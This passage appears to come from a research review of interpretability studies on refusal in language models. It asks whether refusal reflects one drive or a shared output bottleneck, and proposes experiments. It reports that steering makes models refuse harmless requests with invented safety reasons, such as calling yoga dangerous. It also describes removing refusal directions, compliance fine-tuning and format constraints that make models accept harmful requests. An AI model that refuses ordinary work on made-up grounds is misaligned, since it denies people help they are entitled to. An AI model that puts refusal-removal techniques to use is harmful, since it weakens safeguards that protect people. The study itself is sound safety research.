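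The results at layer 31 point, if anything, the other way, toward a single source that serves both kinds of refusal late in the model. Ablating the harmful-request features there also raised compliance with system-prompt questions, by 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). The most important of these features concern apologies, regret and warnings, so Khindkar and Povarova suggest that this layer handles the wording of refusals rather than the content of the request. Someone who thinks there are two circuits could reply that both must eventually use the same words, so some overlap near the output is inevitable.

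The ablation tests also used only 10 to 20 prompts per condition, too few for the comparison between layers. With 20 prompts, a refusal rate of 55% means 11 refusals, with a standard 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. A fall from 20 refusals to 11 is still unlikely to be chance, so the selective effect at layer 20 is probably real for this model and these prompts. But the argument about depth relies on much smaller differences, such as 0.35 against 0.20 for the system-prompt features. The 0.20, measured at layer 20, has an interval of −0.15 to 0.55, so there may have been no effect on compliance at that layer.

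### Different directions change the reasons a model gives

Both groups of researchers found that directions affect how a model refuses as well as whether it does. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma was responding to questions about its system prompt. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.2. The model still refused, but its stated reason became that revealing its guidelines could harm others. Some of the rise reflects stock refusal wording, since the list of phrases included "I cannot provide". Adding the system-prompt direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect.

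Joad and colleagues found that when they added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal by Gemma cited the model's nature or abilities. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. The effect was weaker in Llama, which cited safety most often under the same intervention, in 48% of refusals.

The directions might reflect the topics of the prompts rather than the grounds for refusing them. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompts used to find a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities produced a direction that raised the number of refusals citing the model's abilities or identity from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects of the expected kind (for example, an increase from 26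 to 33), and two had none. The directions therefore seem to carry something besides topic, though the researchers compared the results with the unsteered model, not with the model steered along the original direction.

These results show that a single number, z, cannot be the only link between the request and the reply. If it were, the model could not match its stated reason to the kind of request. Information about the kind of request must reach the later layers by another route, and the residual stream can easily carry it. The bottleneck would then control whether the model refuses but not the explanation it gives.

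Different explanations are weak evidence of different motives, though. A parent who cares only about a child's safety may say "it's too hot" about the stove and "it's too deep" about the lake.

### Cones and steering dimensionality

The experiments on Gemma began with kinds of request. Wollschläger and colleagues instead looked for as many directions as possible that control refusals of harmful requests in general. Their concept cones consist of mixtures of perpendicular basis directions:

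r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0

The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. Every direction inside the cone should control refusal. The researchers checked this by ablating 256 directions sampled from each cone, including the five-dimensional ones.

These cones are harder to explain with a single control variable than the fact that many directions work when added. If refusal depended only on the projection onto c at one layer, ablating each basis direction would remove a share ρ² of the push. For perpendicular directions, those shares can't sum to more than 100%, so five directions could remove at most 20% each on average. That would lower z from 4 to 3.2 and hardly affect refusal. The mechanism must be more complicated, such as several steps at different layers or a threshold that a modest reduction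 is enough to cross.

The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found can be independent without being separate motives. If one direction carried an aversion to weapons and another an aversion to hate speech, ablating the first should not affect refusals of hate speech. But the team optimised each direction to suppress refusals across a general set of harmful requests, so a direction specific to one kind would have scored badly. The independent mechanisms may be more like successive stages of the same refusal, all of them necessary.

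Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Adding directions should improve control up to that number and do almost nothing beyond it. In their two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, safety refusals had a steering dimensionality of one. Even five directions weren't enough to control refusal in general, which they studied with harmless questions and instructions to refuse. Ablating the five directions remained ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent.

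The contrast may be partly due to how they extracted the directions. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of completed replies that refused or agreed to answer the same question. Activations recorded at the end of a refusal may be a poor guide to what caused it.

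Steering dimensionality does not measure the number of sources. The convergent-upstream model of Section 2 has three sources, but its steering dimensionality is one because all three act through z. A single goal that acted through several mechanisms could have a steering dimensionality greater than one.

### Which components write the direction?

A more direct way to look for several inputs is to find which parts of the model write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues did this in four models with up to 24 billion parameters. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks, then looked for a small set of blocks that reproduced the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream. In each model, 10 to 13 blocks, or 28–48%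 of the components before the chosen layer, reproduced 88–101% of the effect.

The largest individual contributions came from attention blocks. Feed-forward blocks contributed less, and two in Qwen3 4B pushed against refusal. The blocks also tended to write most strongly to different entries of the residual stream. The refusal direction therefore looks like a sum of distinct contributions, which is consistent with it being a convergence point.

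But the researchers tested only harmful requests and averaged over them, so the blocks could carry one concern or several, as could the attention heads that Arditi and colleagues ranked. The remaining blocks also had some effect in two of the models. In Qwen3 4B, the chosen blocks were enough to reproduce most of the effect, but removing the direction from the outputs of all the other blocks instead still made the model comply with 34.6% of harmful requests.

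### Separate motives, or separate recognition?

The findings make it hard to argue that one motive causes every refusal. Models can still refuse on instruction after the safety directions are ablated, and some of Gemma's non-safety refusals also survive the ablation. But many of those non-safety refusals need no motive. A model that declines to transcribe an audio file it can't hear does so because it lacks the ability, not because it is averse to transcription. Such cases refute the single-goal model only if it is meant to cover refusals caused by inability, and few people would want to defend that version.

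There is little evidence that different safety refusals have separate motives. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics have cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another. That could reflect one aversion, or one property that the model recognises in all such requests. Models may also represent harmfulness separately from refusal, in which case even a direction shared by all these categories need not be a motive. These studies also have not isolated a source for privacy refusals, or shown that removing one leaves refusals about weapons in place.

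Khindkar and Povarova's double dissociation comes closest to showing two sources, since both groups of features affect refusal and each mainly affects its own kind. But they chose features that were more active on one kind of request than on ordinary questions. Features chosen this way are likely to include some that detect what the request is about, and removing those could produce the same selective effect (Section 2). They suggest that the system-prompt direction mainly detects the category, and that the wording of those refusals comes from later processing. They did not test whether the model still recognised each kind of request after the ablation.

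## Does the refusal direction carry a judgement of harm or only a decision to decline?

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a chat model recognises harm, which Khindkar and Povarova had not tested. They looked for an internal measure of how harmful a request is, separate from the refusal direction, and examined how changing each affects the model's stated judgement.

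### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the formatting tokens that follow the request. Zhao and colleagues compared the last of these tokens with the last token of the request itself in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The model can access the whole request at both positions, but the formatting tokens seem to matter for refusal in particular. Without them, Llama 3 refused 59% of a set of harmful requests instead of 96%, and the other two models also refused less often.

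Most requests can't show whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal, because the two usually go together. The models' mistakes can. Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is a harmless question about a trading strategy. Zhao and colleagues collected harmless requests that the models refused and harmful requests that they accepted, then calculated

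s = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₂)

where x is the activation for one of these requests, μ₁ is the average activation for refused harmful requests, and μ₂ is the average for accepted harmless ones. If s is positive, the request resembles the refused harmful group more closely.

At the last token of the request, harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the average for harmless requests, and harmful requests that it accepted were closer to the average for harmful ones. At the last formatting token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

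These results are averages, and individual requests varied. Zhao and colleagues also used the measure at the last request token as a classifier. It correctly classified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% of those accepted by Llama 3 and 55% of those accepted by Qwen2. So those two models may have accepted many harmful requests because they did not represent them as harmful. The classifier was also correct for between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused.

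### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, each as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the last formatting token. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction, depending on the layer. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use harmfulness when deciding whether to refuse, but that it isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

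Because both directions cause refusals, refusal rates alone can't show whether either one changes the model's judgement. The researchers designed a task in which judging a request harmful and declining it lead to opposite answers. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the answer should switch from "No" to "Certainly" if a direction makes the model judge the request harmful, but stay "No" if the direction only makes the model more inclined to decline.

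The main results, from Qwen2, followed this pattern:

| Intervention | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmfulness direction | Adding it moves answers to "Certainly" | Subtracting it moves answers to "No" |
| Refusal direction | Adding it mostly leaves "No" | Subtracting it mostly leaves "Certainly" |

Zhao and colleagues report similar results in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. They conclude that the harmfulness direction represents the concept of harm and that the refusal direction mainly carries "surface-level refusal signals".

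### Could the task have missed a change in judgement?

The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm but added the refusal direction to every token in the prompt. They used every token for the refusal direction because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect on the answer.

"No" is also a natural way to decline, so the model's answer can hide a change in its judgement. Suppose adding the refusal direction makes a harmless request seem more dangerous, which pushes the answer towards "Certainly". If it also makes the model more inclined to decline, and this pushes the answer twice as hard towards "No", the model will still say "No". Subtracting the direction from harmful requests has the same problem, because it would weaken both pushes.

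Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction acts on the model's answer rather than its judgement of harm. Subtracting the direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". It is hard to see why removing a refusal signal would make a harmless request seem dangerous, so the subtraction probably made the model more likely to say yes.

The researchers set aside the version in which they changed only the tokens before the question, but it is in one respect the better test. In that version, the harmfulness direction altered the answers and the refusal direction hardly did. This is fairly good evidence that the refusal direction is not the model's judgement of the request, although the same result would occur if the direction had no effect at those tokens.

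The wording of the question is another weakness. The models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so Zhao and colleagues used different wordings for different models. They report finding wordings for each model that separated the two directions, which is a weaker test than fixing the wording in advance.

Later results are mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size, the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". So the evidence that a harmfulness direction changes a model's stated judgement is stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models.

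### The separation depends on layer and model

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the later layers until the directions were nearly perpendicular. They report the same pattern in five model families. In Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, Zhao and colleagues found that the most effective layers were 9 for harmfulness and 11 for refusal. If the two directions overlap at a similar depth in that model, adding the harmfulness direction would also have added some of the refusal direction, which might explain part of the 94%.

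*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the cosine between a harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal was much larger in later layers. The harm direction was also nearly the same across languages, with an average cosine of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages tested, so it seems to reflect a request's meaning and not just its wording.

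Zhao and colleagues trained models further on examples of compliance until they accepted harmful requests, and the measure of harmfulness barely changed. This fits the idea that recognition and refusal are separate. But the model's activations at the last formatting token still differed between harmful and harmless requests, although it now accepted both. Adding that difference to the activations for harmless requests made the model refuse them. If activations at this token reflected only what the model was about to do, they should be much the same for both groups. So some information about harm probably reaches the formatting tokens as well.

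Chua and colleagues also found that when models wrote harmful text, their activations projected strongly onto a harmfulness direction computed from reply tokens, even in some cases where the model had not represented the request as harmful. The researchers interpret this as the model recognising what it is writing. However, they computed the direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, so it may partly reflect dangerous subject matter.

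Some of these harmful replies also projected strongly onto a refusal direction, yet the model kept complying. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal came too late to change a reply already under way. If so, the direction may be more like a tendency to decline that matters most at the start of a reply. "A decision to decline" would not quite describe it either, at least once a reply has begun.

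If the refusal direction carries a judgement of harm, ablating it should make a model's moral judgements worse. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). In Llama 3.1 8B, however, ablating the refusal direction lowered this accuracy from 0.75 to 0.604, while ablating random directions left it at about 0.747. In Llama, then, the direction evidently carries something that contributes to moral judgement.

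Reblitz-Richardson looked for the source of this difference with interchange patching, which swaps part of the activation between matched requests and measures how the model's response changes. He swapped only the part along a set of moral directions, computed from stories and ethical examples. The figures below give the share of the full swap's effect that this restricted swap reproduced.

| Model | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
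|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 |

He concludes that refusal in OLMo depends mainly on a narrow representation of harm that lies mostly outside these moral directions, whereas refusal in Llama draws on moral content more broadly. The OLMo result comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses few requests of the kind tested, so it isn't an ideal model for studying refusal.

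### Harmfulness differs more between risk categories

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for several risk categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. The categories were less distinct in Llama 2 than in the two newer models.

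As Section 5 explained, unrelated categories can produce a cosine close to 0.6 when researchers compare them all with the same harmless prompts. The increase from 0.6 to 0.89 is more interesting because it shows that the model represents kinds of harm rather differently at the end of the request, but that those differences have shrunk by the last formatting token.

The researchers then tested whether the differences between categories affect the model's judgement. They gave Qwen2 requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and asked it the question about harm, while subtracting the harmfulness direction of one category at a time. The model answered "No" 100% of the time when they subtracted the direction for the same category, 32% of the time with the political campaigning direction, and 52% with an average over all the categories. Subtracting the adult content direction also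 produced "No" 100% of the time, so the categories are not all distinct.

We would expect this if several kinds of recognition converged on one control point, but it doesn't show that several motives do. In the single-goal model of Section 2, danger, privacy and disclosure are also separate variables before they raise the same goal.

### Why a drive does not need to contain the judgement

Even if the refusal direction does not carry the judgement that a request is harmful, it could still carry a motive to avoid harm. Someone who is afraid of wasps notices a wasp and then feels afraid. If a drug took away the fear, they would still say that wasps can sting. If a different drug made them anxious in an empty room, they might leave without believing there was a wasp in it.

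The single-goal model already has this structure, because recognition of danger, D, comes before the goal, g. Adding 4 to g when D is 0 makes refusal likely, but the model should still answer "No" when asked whether the request is harmful, because that answer depends on D, which hasn't changed. The convergent-upstream model predicts the same result when we add 4 to the projection, z. The reply inversion task therefore counts against identifying z with D, but it can't show whether z is a drive or an output bottleneck.

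We can set out what adding the direction should do under three interpretations:

| What the direction carries | Refusal of a harmless request | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" | Warnings and choice of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement of harm | More likely | Moves towards yes | Probably more cautious |
| An aversion to harm | More likely | Stays at no | More cautious |
| A tendency to decline | More likely | Stays at no | Unchanged |

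The task used by Zhao and colleagues separates the first interpretation from the other two but not the second from the third. It therefore doesn't justify their description of the refusal direction as surface-level, which favors the third interpretation over the second. Only the last column of the table separates an aversion from a tendency to decline. Filling it in would require experiments with choices and trade-offs, which Section 7 discusses.

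A defender of the third interpretation could reply that motives usually affect judgement. Frightened people tend to overestimate danger, so we might expect an aversion strong enough to stop a model from answering an innocent question to make that question seem at least a little more harmful. This argument is reasonable but weak here, because it assumes that a model's motives would influence its beliefs the way emotions influence people's, and because the task could have missed a small change in judgement.

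### Why did yoga become dangerous?

The best-known evidence on the other side is the yoga refusal from Section 1. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, the model wrote that the poses can strain the body and that people should not attempt them without guidance.

On one reading, the added direction produced a judgement of harm, and the model then named a specific harm to fit it. Yoga does cause injuries, and the reply mentions a plausible one. On the other reading, the direction only started a refusal, and the model supplied a reason because refusals usually contain one, much as a receptionist told to turn a caller away but not told why may say that the doctor is busy.

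The other examples favour the second reading. When the researchers asked Gemma to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, the steered model called this "unethical and potentially harmful". It used the same phrase about an essay in favour of lowering the voting age, adding that voting "should not be encouraged or promoted". It also called a list of verbs illegal. If the model had a real concern and was trying to identify what was wrong, we might expect it to give better reasons for some topics than others, and perhaps to admit that it could find nothing wrong with a list of verbs. Instead, it mostly repeated a stock phrase. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit this reading, since their models mostly kept judging harmless requests harmless, but they did not test Gemma.

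However, one example from the opposite intervention does not fit the second reading well. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B and asked it which of five requests it should accept. It sorted them as the unmodified model did, accepting a detective story and a list of attractions in Paris and rejecting three harmful or explicit requests. But its reasons made little sense. It rejected a question about a firebomb on the grounds that the question was factual and did not ask for a creative response, whereas the unmodified model's reason was that such instructions were illegal and potentially dangerous.

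If reasons follow from refusals, a model that says it would reject a request should give the usual reason. Here the model said it would reject the request but didn't give that reason. Together with the yoga example, this suggests that the direction also influences whether the model treats harm as a reason, even when it doesn't determine which requests the model classifies as unacceptable. That would fit an aversion to harm, or a mixture of refusal and harm in a direction derived from harmful prompts. This is a single example, though, and a question about its own behaviour may just have confused the modified model.

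Joad and colleagues found that different directions change the reasons Gemma gives, which also suggests a mixture. A more direct test would be to give an unsteered Gemma the opening words of the yoga refusal and let it finish the sentence. If it also wrote that yoga was dangerous, those words would be enough to explain the reason. If it wrote something else, the direction must have contributed more than the refusal.

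### What happens after the direction

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how an added direction produces a refusal. They obtained three steering vectors for refusal, one by the usual difference in means, one by training it to make refusing replies more likely, and one by training it to favour one kind of reply over its opposite. They added all three at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

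The researchers then looked for the circuit that each vector uses, meaning the set of connections between later components that carries its effect. They ran each model with and without steering and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the reply. To check a circuit, they steered the model while holding every connection outside it at its unsteered value. The share of the steering effect that remains is the circuit's faithfulness:

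faithfulness = (effect with only the circuit − effect with no connections) ÷ (effect with all connections − effect with no connections)

About 10% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of the effect. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10% of the effect.

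The vectors can have similar effects despite their low cosine similarity because only some of their entries matter much. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the entries to zero, depending on the model, and the vectors kept most of their effect. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance.

These results suggest that the bottleneck, if there is one, may be the set of connections downstream of the refusal direction, because vectors that point in different directions cause refusal through many of the same connections. But Cheng and colleagues made all three vectors for the same purpose and added them at the same layer, which would make overlap more likely. They studied only refusal, so we don't know whether a vector for cheerfulness or formality would also use many of these connections. If it did, the circuit would be a general route for steering, and we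 would learn little about refusal from it. A drive would also need some route to the reply, so a shared circuit is compatible with either hypothesis.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the roles of attention scores and attention values separately. The scores determine which earlier tokens a component takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, though by as much as 15% in one test. Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64%. So steering depends little on changing which tokens the model attends to.

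This is relevant to the yoga example. If the added direction produced a concern that made the model search the request for danger, we might expect the model to attend to different words, and freezing the attention scores should then prevent many of the refusals. Freezing them prevented few, but the experiment measured only whether the model refused, not its stated reasons. A concern could also change what the model takes from each word without changing which words it attends to.

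When the researchers translated the vectors' effects on individual attention heads into words, they found terms for both refusal and harm, including "forbidding", "safety" and "malignant". They selected these terms from longer lists, so the result is only suggestive, but it is further evidence that the usual steering vectors do not isolate refusal from harm.

### Refusal depends on the form of the answer

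In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts on the same hazardous subject matter that called for different forms of answer. The models almost never refused questions in one form that they often refused in another. Llama's activations also aligned much less closely with the refusal direction in the form it rarely refused, but in Qwen this difference was weak.

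The researchers attribute the effect to competition within the model. In the second form, the components that select the answer do so before a refusal has developed. Disabling some of these components in Llama made the first word of a refusal somewhat more likely, though still unlikely. Disabling random components in the same layers did not have this effect. Refusal did not return in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

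The refusal direction's activity depended heavily on what kind of reply the model was preparing, even though the subject matter was the same in both forms. If the direction carried the model's judgement of harm, its activity should have depended mainly on the subject matter. The result fits a control specific to one kind of response, which becomes active when the model is about to write a reply it could decline to write.

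The model could still have a drive, such as an aversion to causing harm. A brief answer may do less harm than a full explanation because it usually gives a reader less to act on, so a model with this aversion might sensibly refuse only the explanation. A restricted form of answer also leaves no room for a warning or a safer alternative, so even a strong aversion might have no visible effect.

Epifantsev and colleagues measured the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request. If harmfulness stayed high while refusal fell, the form of the answer would be acting after the model recognizes harm and before it refuses. If both fell, the model might not have represented the request as harmful, and the result would be much weaker evidence about how refusal is controlled.

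## Which experiments would separate one drive from a shared bottleneck?

A single drive and a shared output bottleneck can give the same results when researchers ablate the refusal direction, add it, or ask the model whether a request is harmful. Seven further tests could better distinguish the two. Six are for chat models, and the seventh checks those six on small models whose goals the researchers have chosen.

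A bookshop's chat model can illustrate all of these experiments. Suppose its trainers taught it to decline requests for the ending of a detective novel, the contents of another customer's gift-wrapped parcel, and the answers to Friday's quiz. The model may have one drive to avoid spoiling surprises, or three unrelated rules that share one way of refusing. Both accounts predict that the model will reveal the novel's ending if researchers ablate its refusal direction, and will decline to give the shop's opening hours if they add the direction.

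Of the four arrangements in Section 2, two have a single source (a unitary drive and single-source response control) and two have several (a common evaluative hub and a final common path). The shared variable affects warnings and choices as well as refusals only in the unitary drive and the common evaluative hub.

### Remove one source and check recognition

To look for a separate source of the quiz refusals, researchers would find a component that is more active on quiz requests, hold it at its average level for ordinary requests, and count refusals of all three kinds. They would also check that the model still recognises a quiz request, for example by asking it to sort messages into "novel", "parcel", "quiz" and "other", which gives it nothing to refuse.

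| Does the model still recognise quiz requests? | Which refusals disappear? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Quiz only | The researchers removed a detector |
| Yes | Quiz only | The researchers removed a separate source, or cut the link from a detector to a single goal |
| Yes | All three | The researchers removed a single source or the shared control point |
| No | All three | The intervention was too broad |

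The first row has the problem that Section 2 described, since a single drive would also need separate detectors. The second row is more informative, because the model recognizes a quiz request and answers it but still withholds information about novels and parcels.

That result is still consistent with the cut link. To rule it out, researchers could activate the quiz component while a customer asks for a review of a novel. If the component feeds a general aversion to spoiling surprises, the model should give away less of the plot. If the component is a separate source of quiz refusals, activating it might make the model decline to write the review, but it shouldn't make the review give away less.

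The experiment needs two other controls. Removing random components of the same size should change nothing. After removing the quiz component, researchers should be able to restore the refusals by adding the missing amount to the projection onto r̂. If they can't, the intervention has probably damaged something later in the model.

Khindkar and Povarova ran part of this test. They removed refusals of one kind and mostly spared the other, but they did not check recognition. Zhao and colleagues ran the other part and found that their models still recognized harm after the training that made them comply. But that training reduced refusals of harmful requests in general, so the experiment could not show whether different concerns have different sources.

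### Detectors are easy to mistake for motives

When researchers look for a source by comparing two sets of requests, much of what they find will reflect the requests' subject matter. Khindkar and Povarova looked up descriptions of the 15 sparse autoencoder features that most distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones at layer 20. Only three were directly about harm, and four were about neighbouring subjects such as biology procedures and programming. At layer 9, the leading features concerned topics like step-by-step guides and DIY. A question about putting up a shelf would presumably activate those features too.

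A direction that identifies a concept very accurately may have little influence on what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions, from one designed to classify texts well to the ordinary difference in means. It tested models from three families and held the side effects of steering constant. In a sweep over layers for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 cases.

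*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B received harmless but conflicting instructions about format, such as whether to use bullets or numbers in a list. One direction separated the two sides better than any other the researchers tried. Steering with it raised their score for changing which side the model took only from 0.132 to 0.156, and also caused refusals and repetition. A direction that separated the sides less well raised the score to 0.530.

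Researchers looking for sources of refusal should choose candidates by their effect on refusal, then test them on a separate set of prompts.

### Vary the means

If the refusal direction carries an aversion to spoiling surprises, adding it should change more than refusals. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop model what a novel is like, and the model can look it up with a tool that returns the publisher's blurb or one that returns the whole plot. Under a unitary drive or a common evaluative hub, adding the direction should make the model more likely to use the blurb tool, to write a spoiler-free review rather than one that gives away the ending, and to send a customer who wants quiz answers to practice questions instead. Under single-source response control or a final common path, adding it should increase refusals but leave these choices unchanged.

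Researchers would add the direction at strengths too low to cause many refusals, because a model that refuses everything makes no choices. They would also swap the order of the options, try random directions of the same length, and include choices with nothing at stake, such as whether to look up the price of the hardback or the paperback.

A more demanding version uses a case where declining would defeat the supposed goal. A customer says that her brother is about to open a page that reveals the murderer, and asks the model to send him a warning. An aversion to spoiling surprises should make the model more willing to send it, while a mere tendency to decline should make it less willing. This is similar to the experiment in which Falkner's mice stopped poking a port once it no longer brought a rival they could attack.

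*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a convenient design for measuring choices. The researchers showed a model two tasks and asked it to choose one and do it, but stopped the reply right after the choice. They used the same 1,500 randomised pairs in every condition. Applied to refusal, this design would record what the model chooses before it could refuse partway through the work.

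The closest steering experiment used a preference direction instead of a refusal direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They gave each task a score that reflected how often the model chose it, then found a direction in the activations that predicted these scores, which they call the preference vector. In Gemma 3 27B, they added this vector to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracted it from the activations for the words describing the other. Across the range of strengths they used, the probability of choosing the first task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions had no effect.

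Subtracting the preference vector also changed other kinds of behaviour. It made Gemma refuse some harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns, and lowered its stated willingness to do tasks. In another experiment, Gemma read business documents, some of which concealed an ethical problem. Without steering, it reported no problems in the documents that had none. Subtracting the vector from a particular passage made it report problems in 49% of these documents, compared with 2% when the researchers changed a neutral passage of similar length instead. We would expect roughly this pattern from a drive or a hub, with one variable affecting choices, refusals and warnings.

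But this isn't evidence that the refusal direction does the same. Gilg and colleagues point out that subtracting the preference vector does not always cause refusals, and that adding it once made Gemma turn down a task as beneath it. The vector also doesn't seem to push toward a fixed goal. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, adding the vector made its answers more evil. The vector may represent how much the model's current character favours something, rather than an aversion to harm.

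In the second model, Qwen 3.5 122B, the preference vector predicted scores even better than in Gemma (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.87), but steering with it had no comparable effect. This is another case where a direction's accuracy as a detector didn't show how well it would steer the model. No published study seems to have added the refusal direction itself while a model chose between tasks or tools.

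### Attach a cost to declining

To measure how strongly something pushes the bookshop model to decline, researchers could offer it points for answering and find the offer at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. Extending the formula of Section 2, suppose that

probability of declining = σ(z − 2 − c/10)

where c is the number of points the model loses by declining. For a quiz request z is 4, so the chance is even when c is 20. If researchers add 1 to z, the even point moves to 30. In this example, each unit of the projection is worth ten points.

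A model could give up 20 points without having a goal. An output bottleneck could add up reasons for and against declining, with points among them, and produce the same smooth trade-off as a drive. Measuring how many points a model gives up to decline therefore separates one drive from a shared bottleneck only if the model can also give up points by doing something other than declining.

One experiment would let the model choose between jobs, such as writing a review that reveals the ending for 50 points or a spoiler-free review for 30. Under a unitary drive or a hub, adding the refusal direction should increase the number of points the model will give up both to decline a request and to choose the spoiler-free job. The two amounts needn't be equal, but treatments that have equal effects on one should also have equal effects on the other, as in Miller's argument about thirst. Under the other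 two arrangements, adding the direction should increase only the number of points the model will give up to decline.

Such trade-offs are hard to interpret even in experiments without steering. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) asked nine models to maximise points, then told them that the choice with the most points came with pain, or that another choice came with pleasure. Without pain or pleasure, every model chose the most points in all 50 runs. Four of the nine made trade-offs, switching once the stated pain or pleasure passed some level. Others might have given absolute priority to avoiding pain, but the paper notes that safety training could have imposed a rule that hid a more graded response. Such a rule could also hide a graded response in refusal. If the bookshop model won't reveal the quiz answers whatever it is offered, researchers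 would have to ask for something milder, such as the first letter of one answer.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models could enter four rooms containing letters on different themes. When reaching the favourite theme cost ten times as much as reaching the least liked, Claude Opus 4's figure for the favourite fell from 42% to 36%. When the reward for the favourite was instead ten times smaller than the reward for the least liked, the figure fell from 42% to 33%. The paper acknowledges that some of these choices could come from following the coins without weighing them against the content. A control for the bookshop test would therefore offer the same points for two equally discreet reviews. There seems to be no published cost test that also changes the refusal direction.

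### Cross inputs with outputs

The choice and cost tests could each succeed by luck with one well-chosen output. Measuring several outputs for several inputs and checking whether a single variable can account for all the results would be more convincing.

Suppose input i raises the variable by aᵢ, and each unit of the variable raises output j by bⱼ. The effect of input i on output j is then aᵢ × bⱼ. Take a = (1, 2, 3) for requests about novels, parcels and quizzes, and b = (2, 1, 0.5) for refusals, warnings and the choice of a discreet task:

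| | Refusals (2) | Warnings (1) | Discreet choice (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parcel (2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Quiz (3) | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table is called rank-one. We can check this by taking any two rows and any two columns, multiplying the two numbers on each diagonal, and subtracting one product from the other. For novels and parcels, with refusals and warnings, this difference, called the determinant, is 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 0. It is zero for every such block because both diagonals multiply the same two a's and the same two b's.

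If quiz requests raised the discreet choice by 3 instead of 1.5, the block for parcels and quizzes, with warnings and discreet choices, would give 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 3 rather than 0. One variable could then no longer explain the table, and something about quiz requests must affect the choice without going through that variable.

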